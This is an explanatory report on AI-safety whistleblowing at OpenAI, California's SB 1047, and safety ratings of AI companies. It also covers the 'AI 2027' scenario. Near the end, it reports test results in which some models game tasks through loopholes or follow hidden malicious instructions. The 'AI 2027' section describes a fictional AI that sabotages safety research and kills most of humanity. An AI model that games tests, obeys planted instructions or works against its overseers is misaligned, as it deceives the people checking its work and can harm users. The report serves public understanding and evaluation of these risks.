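A fuller explanation might still have failed to persuade employees. OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back whatever he had done. But the board's vague announcement made it easy for them to see their own interest and the company's as the same.

The episode was only partly the fight between caution and profit that many journalists described. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a summary but no full report. Toner's account is also mostly about honesty, though a board that receives false information about safety tests cannot oversee safety. At the trial,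 Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe.

In Hirschman's terms, the directors had the strongest form of voice, the power to dismiss the person they objected to. Their attempt to use it failed, and the company lost some of its internal critics. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that their experience had convinced them that AI companies could not regulate themselves under pressure to make a profit.

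### Sutskever and Leike leave

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both men announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving.

Sutskever left politely, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build general AI that was safe and beneficial. Like the founders of Anthropic in 2021, he made no public demands of the company and responded to his disagreements by starting a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, a month later.

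Three days after resigning, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. His complaint was unusually precise for a resignation because OpenAI had promised the team a specific share of computing power, one fifth. *Fortune* reported later that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share. Altman replied to Leike that he was right that OpenAI had much more to do. The company then closed the team and moved its work elsewhere. In August Altman said OpenAI still intended to devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety, but across the entire company. Outsiders cannot check this broader promise, since almost any work on making a product reliable might count as safety.

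Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May. His resignation failed by his own test, which was whether OpenAI would give more resources to his kind of research, though it may have helped the competitor that hired him. Later in 2024, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. Campbell, a member of the team, found nothing suitable elsewhere in the company and left. She testified that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done".

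### The exit contracts

Few others who left OpenAI said why. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, found one reason in the documents the company gave departing employees.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's future profits. Equity "vests" over several years, and employees generally regard the vested part as pay they have already earned. For many it was worth more than their salaries. The company used it as follows:

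1. A departing employee received a letter saying that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested equity. Hasnain, a blogger, quotes the wording from Vox's report.
2. The agreement barred her from criticising OpenAI for the rest of her life. It also forbade her to reveal that it existed, according to the passage from Vox in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.
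3. If she refused, the company claimed the right to cancel the equity. Other clauses let it keep former employees out of the sales in which they could turn equity into cash, so even someone who kept her stake might be unable to sell it.

Vox found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to consult a lawyer. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

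The secrecy protected the arrangement because people who had signed could not warn their colleagues about it, and new recruits had no way to know that they might one day face the same choice. Only someone who refused to sign could safely describe the contract, and refusing could cost that person a great deal of money.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused. He had left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million. He said it was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

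OpenAI retreated within a week of the first report:

- On 17 May Vox described the agreement and Kokotajlo's refusal.
- On 18 May Altman confirmed that the papers had contained a clause on cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, that he was embarrassed and that he "did not know this was happening". The company had been correcting its papers for about a month, he added, and any worried former employee could contact him.
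- On 22 May Vox published leaked documents. One, dated 10 April 2023, had Altman's signature on it, according to Business Insider. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the threat. Kwon told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.
- On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity or enforce the promises not to criticise it. It made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

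Altman may have signed without reading the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. Some former employees did not believe him. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune (2025) reports that one, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

### A warning that changed a company's conduct

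This case meets the tests of influence better than any earlier warning. The complaint concerned particular clauses, so anyone with a new copy of the papers could check whether OpenAI had removed them, even though Kokotajlo had not published a list of demands. OpenAI dropped the five-year-old clauses six days after the first report. Altman responded directly to the reports. Sayidali and colleagues likewise conclude that the company backed down because of media coverage, and note that the law offered little protection.

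OpenAI gave the main rival explanation, that it had already found the problem in April. That might explain why it would have changed the papers for future leavers, but not why it released people who had already signed. The company offered those releases case by case after the first report, and to nearly everyone the day after Vox published the documents. The April discovery may not have been independent of the critics either, because Kokotajlo left that month and his refusal to sign may have led someone to look at the clause again. No public document shows whether that happened.

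Current employees probably applied as much pressure as the public did. They had just learned that the company could take away most of their pay, and OpenAI needed to keep them from leaving for Google or Anthropic. But they learned this from the reports, so their anger was one way the disclosure had its effect and hardly a separate cause. No new AI system or accident offers a better explanation either.

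However, OpenAI gave up a contract without changing how it built or tested AI. The concession was easy to make, because the company said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and because the clauses were hard to defend. Business Insider quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Documents also proved Kokotajlo's complaint, and hundreds of employees stood to lose money from the same clauses. People who warn of extinction usually lack these advantages. Kokotajlo had resigned because he feared how OpenAI would handle human-level AI, and that fear led to no comparable change.

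### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies knew far more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to tell governments. Until governments could oversee the companies, they wrote, insiders were among the few people who could hold them to account. But they said that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

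Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory to criticise the industry under his own name while still working at a lab. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

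The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to report such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It should let them raise concerns openly with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
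4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding, because it would let employees break confidentiality agreements. The signatories therefore added a condition that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first and reveal secrets to the public only if it failed. This would give companies that wanted to keep their secrets a reason to build a good channel.

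Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' specific charges thin. The signatories could reply that confidentiality was what they were complaining about. Kokotajlo did give *The New York Times* one concrete example, that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this but later confirmed it. The case shows that insiders had checkable information, but it is a breach of procedure and is little evidence of whether the technology threatens humanity.

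### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards.

The complaint avoided the problem the June signatories had described, which was that no law forbade building a dangerous model. An SEC rule does forbid impeding people from reporting possible breaches of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement, so the whistleblowers could argue that the contracts themselves were illegal without proving anything about AI. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement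 terms. The SEC had announced no penalty by the end of 2024. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the complaint, pressed OpenAI for its records and proposed a whistleblower law for AI workers in May 2025.

### Insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee, which had questioned Altman the year before, heard from four insiders: Toner; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the June letter; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

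Saunders told the senators that human-level AI could arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. These statements deserve different weight because he knew about the security from working there, while his forecast was an opinion on which well-informed people disagreed. Toner testified that many people inside the labs took seriously the prospect of building machines as capable as humans, and that some of them thought this could lead to human extinction. Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation did not work.

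The hearing gave insiders the kind of platform that chief executives had in 2023. Its clearest contribution was a sworn public record of complaints that people had previously heard through podcasts and anonymous quotations. It did not lead to a law that year.

### Which principles the companies adopted

No frontier lab accepted all four principles of the June letter. OpenAI had already met most of the first in May, so the letter cannot have caused that. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, after people on an internet forum raised this, one of its founders said that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone with safety concerns. In October, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety rules, that no such clause could stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause.

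Companies adopted parts of the second and third principles. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. The Decoder notes that Altman was a member of the committee. He left it in September. The signatories had asked for much more than a hotline run for the company. They wanted a channel that reached regulators and an outside body, with anonymity that employees could verify. In October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which confirmed that employees had the right to report to government agencies. Anthropic's new rules let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, but to a company officer.

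The labs' concessions required little of them, and none of the labs promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information as a last resort. Google DeepMind made no public commitment to any of the four principles in 2024.

### California's SB 1047

Insiders also tried to change the law in California, where most of the labs have their headquarters. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. It also covered modified versions on which someone else had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

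The AI safety bill that Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have turned the companies' promises into duties, which the warnings of 2023 did not do. Developers of the models it covered would have had to write a safety plan, follow it and submit it to the state attorney general, hire outside auditors, and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill was aimed at disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers.

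Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. So did Musk, although it would have covered his own AI company. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote in August that they had joined OpenAI to make AI safe and had resigned because they lost trust in the company. They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but that his company now opposed the bill. In September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The current employees took some risk, because several of their employers had lobbied against the bill.

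OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Google, Meta and large investors also opposed it, as did Yann LeCun of Meta. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a pioneer of computer vision, warned that it would harm university research and open models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot know what strangers will do with an open model, and may hesitate to release one if a court might hold them responsible. Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, said lawmakers should regulate harmful uses and leave the underlying technology alone. Some critics and some supporters of the bill had commercial interests. Li, for example, had a start-up funded by an investment firm that fought the bill.

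Wiener answered part of the objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models that developers still controlled. In August he weakened the bill further, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by removing a proposed state agency and limiting lawsuits over harm that had not yet happened. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill at the end of the month.

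Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he first warned that the bill could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wrote that rules should follow evidence about what AI systems can do. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

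Newsom's first two reasons conflict. If small models are also dangerous, a law should cover more developers, including the start-ups and universities that opponents wanted to protect, but if the burden is too heavy, it should cover fewer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog thezvi, added that restricting uses comes too late once someone has built an unsafe system, because the state cannot enforce the limits on users or on the system itself. Newsom's argument about uses is stronger for ordinary harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the danger depends on how people use a model. The model's abilities matter more for loss of control, the fear that had motivated many of the bill's supporters.

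The veto denied the insiders a specific, checkable demand, but Newsom did not dismiss their fear. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. His message does not show whether the employees' letter had persuaded him of that. According to Legal Dive, Wiener replied that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on a new approach and chose Fei-Fei Li as one of the group's leaders.

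## Media lists of influential people and safety ratings of companies, 2023 to 2026

Gavin Newsom's veto in September 2024 left the safety promises of American AI companies voluntary, and no public body had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. Outsiders had already begun to judge the industry. TIME magazine published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2023, and researchers at Stanford University began scoring companies' transparency a month later. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters of 2015 and 2023, started grading companies on safety. These lists and grades may give critics standing or embarrass companies, but they do not necessarily change how anyone builds AI.

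### How TIME chooses its list

TIME's editors choose the names by judgement and publish no scoring formula. For the 2025 edition, they reviewed the year's main stories about AI and asked expert sources and industry leaders for recommendations, according to Climate Change AI (2025), a non-profit whose co-founder was on that list. For the second edition, TIME (2024) also consulted people from the first, which gave them some say in who was added. Sam Jacobs, the editor-in-chief, called the first list "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI (Princeton University, *TIME magazine’s TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians*, 2023).

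TIME has commercial ties to companies on its list. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, bought the magazine with his wife in 2018, and a Salesforce executive appeared on the list in both 2023 and 2025. OpenAI has licensed TIME's archive since 2024. There is no evidence that either tie affected who was chosen, and OpenAI's leaders would belong on any such list.

The names change too quickly for the list to measure influence. In 2024, 91 of the 100 people were new, and in 2025 only 16 had appeared before. *TIME Unveils 2025 TIME100 AI, Naming 100 People Shaping Artificial Intelligence* (Particle News, 2025) attributes the 2025 changes to rapid turnover in who holds influence. A simpler explanation is that editors want new names, and TIME wrote in 2024 that it had looked for "the best new additions". Benzinga (2026) expressed surprise that the 2026 list omitted Jensen Huang,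 the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had appeared in the first three editions.

### Who appears on the list

TIME sorts the people on its AI list into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The count below covers only the Leaders in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) and in the 2025 and 2026 editions, so it does not give shares of the whole list.

Each entry counts once, even if it names two or three people, and its group depends on the job TIME prints beside the name. Company leaders run, fund or hold senior posts in businesses that make or use AI, including their research institutes. Safety researchers study how to prevent AI catastrophes. Critics of present harms work mainly on problems such as discrimination. Former insiders are people whose main public role is to criticise a lab they have left.

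| Edition | Leaders entries | Company leaders | Safety researchers | Critics of present harms | Former insiders | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two exceptions in 2026 are Arvind Raman, the acting head of the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, and A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*. Sulzberger's newspaper is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission, so he would count as a critic of present harms under a looser rule. If people were classified by their careers instead of their current jobs, Elon Musk and the Amodeis would also count as former insiders, since Musk sat on OpenAI's board and the Amodeis worked there.

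TIME put most critics outside its Leaders category, which naturally fills with executives. The first edition included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn of catastrophe; Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticise present harms; and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to exaggerated claims about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo joined in 2024, a few months after the public learned that he had refused OpenAI's exit contract, and Senator Bernie Sanders joined in 2026. The editors thus included critics but presented them as people who think about AI or influence it, and presented companies as the ones leading it.

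TIME's Person of the Year for 2025 had the same emphasis. The title goes to whoever most influenced the year's events, for better or worse, so it does not imply approval. Catalini (2025), in *Time names ‘Architects of AI’ as its 2025 Person of the Year*, reports that the editors chose the people building the technology. One cover showed eight of them, including Musk, Huang, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all of whom ran companies or labs. The choice was reasonable under TIME's criterion, because no campaigner affected events in 2025 as much as the companies did.

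### Whether inclusion brings access

TIME gives the people it lists some access to one another. The magazine wrote in 2024 that it wanted to put people like Sundar Pichai of Google and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, "in dialogue", and it held a dinner for the 2025 list (TIME, 2025). Inclusion also serves as a credential. Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth campaign group Encode, was 18 when she became the youngest person on the first list, according to the Daily Tribune. She is now one of the Future of Life Institute's graders, and the institute mentions the list in her biography. Businesses also issue press releases about the list. The State of AI (2026) noted two within hours of the 2026 announcement, one from a Chinese robot maker and one from Shutterstock.

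Most of the people TIME listed were already influential. Hinton had warned the world's press, and Altman had met heads of government, before they appeared on the list in September 2023. Sanders had been a senator for almost two decades when he was listed. The list more plausibly helped Revanur, but she had founded Encode in 2020 and had campaigned on AI laws since then. Separating access from recognition would require comparing people on the list with those who narrowly missed it, but TIME does not publish the names it rejected.

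### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies school grades. The institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and says it wants to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its president, Max Tegmark, had been more diplomatic about the first edition. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes him as telling IEEE Spectrum that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody".

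The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, and produces each grade in three steps:

1. Staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, safety tests and news reports. They also send each company 35 questions about matters such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.
2. Seven experts read the evidence and grade the companies in up to six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Six are academics, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and the seventh is Revanur. They grade only the domains they know, against fixed standards, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
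3. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
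| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Letter grades can make small changes look larger than they are. A C+ requires a score of 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 in 2026. The indicators and graders have also changed since the first edition, so comparisons across the whole table are rough.

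Companies score worst on existential safety, meaning their plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D for this. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

### Transparency scores and commitment trackers

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures only how much companies disclose. Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators about how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much energy it used to train the model. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies and can contest the researchers' decisions.

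| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

A company could score 100 by describing a dangerous system in full. Transparency still matters for safety, because outsiders can't judge risks they know nothing about.

Other researchers check whether companies keep their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues, several of them also at Stanford, scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The companies averaged only 17 per cent on protecting their models from theft, though the scores relied on public information and a careful company has reason to keep its security measures secret. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked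 which companies kept a promise made at the Seoul summit of May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by the following February. These frameworks are companies' written plans for finding severe risks in their models and deciding what to do about them.

Some trackers depend on very few people. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and last updated both in September 2025. The raters also share material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings, so poor ratings from both are not two independent findings. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

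### How organisations respond to rankings

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They found that people change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring them, and described two ways this happens. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps meaningless difference in rank leads good applicants to choose the higher-ranked school, which then actually becomes better. The second is commensuration, which reduces unlike qualities to a single number and draws attention to whatever that number includes.

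Law schools moved money and effort towards what the magazine counted. Some gave scholarships to applicants with high test scores instead of those in need. Others placed weaker students in part-time programmes, where their test results did not count, or gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate. Deans who thought the rankings were foolish still did these things because applicants and donors took the rankings seriously.

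AI companies have similar opportunities. Each domain makes up a sixth of the AI Safety Index, so a whole extra grade for information sharing adds about 0.17 points to the total, as much as one for existential safety. A company can earn the first by publishing documents, while the second may depend on research problems that nobody has solved. OpenAI could have recovered its C+ in 2026 by gaining 0.12 points in any one domain. On its website, the Future of Life Institute advises companies on raising their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice is substantive, such as stopping OpenAI's leaders from overriding their safety advisers, but some of it is to publish a policy.

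The institute found that Meta's treatment of critics may have fallen short of its written whistleblowing policy. The policy scored reasonably well, but the graders objected that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. There is no evidence that Meta wrote the policy to please the graders.

The law school rankings were powerful because applicants used them to decide where to study. AI ratings would need a comparable audience, and there are four candidates:

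- **The press.** A grade is easy to report, and bad ones make headlines. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the headline. Embarrassment works only on companies that mind, however. When Reuters asked xAI about its grade that December, it received what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".
- **Customers.** eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the grades to business readers but cautioned that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs. IBM, which sells AI to businesses, has advertised its score of 95 on the 2025 transparency index, the highest of any company.
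- **Recruits.** A safety researcher with several offers may avoid a company with an F, but nobody has published evidence that the grades affect hiring. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before the first index appeared, so researchers can evidently compare employers without one.
- **Regulators.** Officials could turn an indicator into a legal duty. So far the clearest borrowing has gone the other way, since the institute now gives its graders the relevant provisions of European and American state law as a reference.

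### What companies did after low grades

The best evidence that a rating changed companies' conduct comes from the transparency index. For the second edition, the Stanford researchers asked companies to submit reports on the 100 indicators. The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of almost 17 indicators each. Another cause is very unlikely, because the request was specific, the response came within months, and the companies wrote the reports for the index. But the researchers approached 19 companies and scored only the 14 that agreed to take part, so part of the rise in the average score may reflect which companies volunteered.

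Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 to meet a deadline it had agreed to at the Seoul summit, months before the first AI Safety Index. That index gave Meta a failing grade in late 2024, which may have added a little pressure. Meta's grade rose to a D in the next edition, after the framework was published.

xAI published only a draft framework that February and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the company had missed its own deadline, and the final version appeared in August. By then xAI had received a D from the Future of Life Institute, and its chatbot Grok had caused a scandal by praising Hitler. European rules for general-purpose models had also just taken effect, and xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the code of practice that accompanies them. The tracker made the delay public, but any of these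 other pressures could explain why xAI finally acted.

The wider improvement in safety frameworks is also hard to attribute to the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded a framework by 2026, but the Future of Life Institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. The risk of fines would have given companies reason to write these documents even if nobody had graded them.

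Later scores are evidence against a lasting effect. The average score on the transparency index fell back to about 40 in 2025, close to where it began, although the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies that disclose little. On the AI Safety Index, four companies' grades fell between winter 2025 and summer 2026, one rose and three stayed the same. Two new indicators, on military use and serious incidents, may have lowered some grades.

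Companies also withdrew promises that had earned them credit in the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the graders' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, which revised its safety policy in February 2026, kept both its C+ and first place. A ranking gives companies little reason to keep their pledges when all the leaders retreat at once, because none of them loses its position. The grades could have prevented a steeper decline, but there is no comparable group of ungraded frontier labs to test this.

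### Objections to the raters

Critics can object that the Future of Life Institute is grading companies it campaigns against. It demanded a pause in 2023, and much of its money comes from cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million at the time, that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, and they work unpaid, but one grader, Krueger, proposed the 2023 extinction statement and another, Russell, signed the pause letter.

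The institute can reply that it publishes its evidence, so anyone who distrusts the panel can grade the companies again. The results also don't suggest favours for donors, since Musk financed the institute's first research programme and his company xAI received an F. However, the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven largely agreed or a few severe graders lowered a company's grade.

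A second complaint is that the ratings reward paperwork. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume they are telling the truth. It argues that employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to its written commitments. Still, a good grade is easy to misread. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic came first in the same edition whose graders criticised its "questionable military engagements". Reports had linked its technology to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. Anthropic's C+ measures its policies and research against fixed standards and does not show that its products do no harm.

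Companies can also refuse to take part. Five answered the institute's questions for the winter 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a win for transparency. Five also answered in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out for the first time. Only Meta's grade rose, while xAI's fell to an F. Answering is one of the indicators and gives graders more evidence to reward, so both changes may be partly due to disclosure rather than safety. The institute accepts that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, but it could argue that companies asking the public to trust them with a dangerous technology should be willing to answer its 35 questions.

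Raters can avoid some of these problems by testing the models directly. The security company Gray Swan has launched a tracker that does this, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its 17 tests measures how often a model cheats by using a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of cases. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent, although Google DeepMind has a C on the AI Safety Index and xAI has an F. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, so how the companies rank depends heavily on the test and the model.

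Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the results will start a "race to the top". The company says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings. But Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, so it too has ties to companies it rates. The connection did not obviously help Nvidia, since one of its models was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, which misled it 94.3 per cent of the time.

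## Scenarios, books, coalition letters and organised opposition in 2025

Safety grades mostly reach people who already follow the AI industry, so in 2025 critics looked for other audiences. They published a bestselling book and a story that put dates on the end of human control, briefed legislators in private, and made a legal argument to the two state officials who could stop OpenAI from changing its structure. Their opponents also organised, using election funds and subpoenas.

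### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit contract, set up a small research group called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario that describes stage by stage how superintelligence arrives. He wrote it with the forecasters Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, and that nobody had written a plausible one from beginning to end.

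In the scenario, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 its systems can do nearly all its programming. China steals the model. OpenBrain's AI then improves itself to superintelligence within about a year, and its aims diverge from its makers'. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research. An employee resigns and leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, which forces a committee of officials and executives to vote on whether to slow down. The leak doesn't determine the outcome in this former insider's story, which has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and regains control.

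The writers thought the race more likely. They also tried to write an ending in which people paused for longer, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, though the team could not know how many read to the end. Vice-President JD Vance said in May that he had read the paper. He was speaking to the columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, Interesting Times. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* cites the Vance interview as evidence that readers took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI.

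Vance's remark counts as a citation, but the team had not yet published any policy recommendations, so he had none to accept or refuse. That July the administration published a plan titled "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".

### How the forecast has held up

Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as fiction meant to persuade. Unlike most warnings, the scenario made predictions that anyone could check. Its team graded it in February and August 2026.

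| Prediction | Outcome, according to the team |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the tasks in a test of software repair by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
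| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

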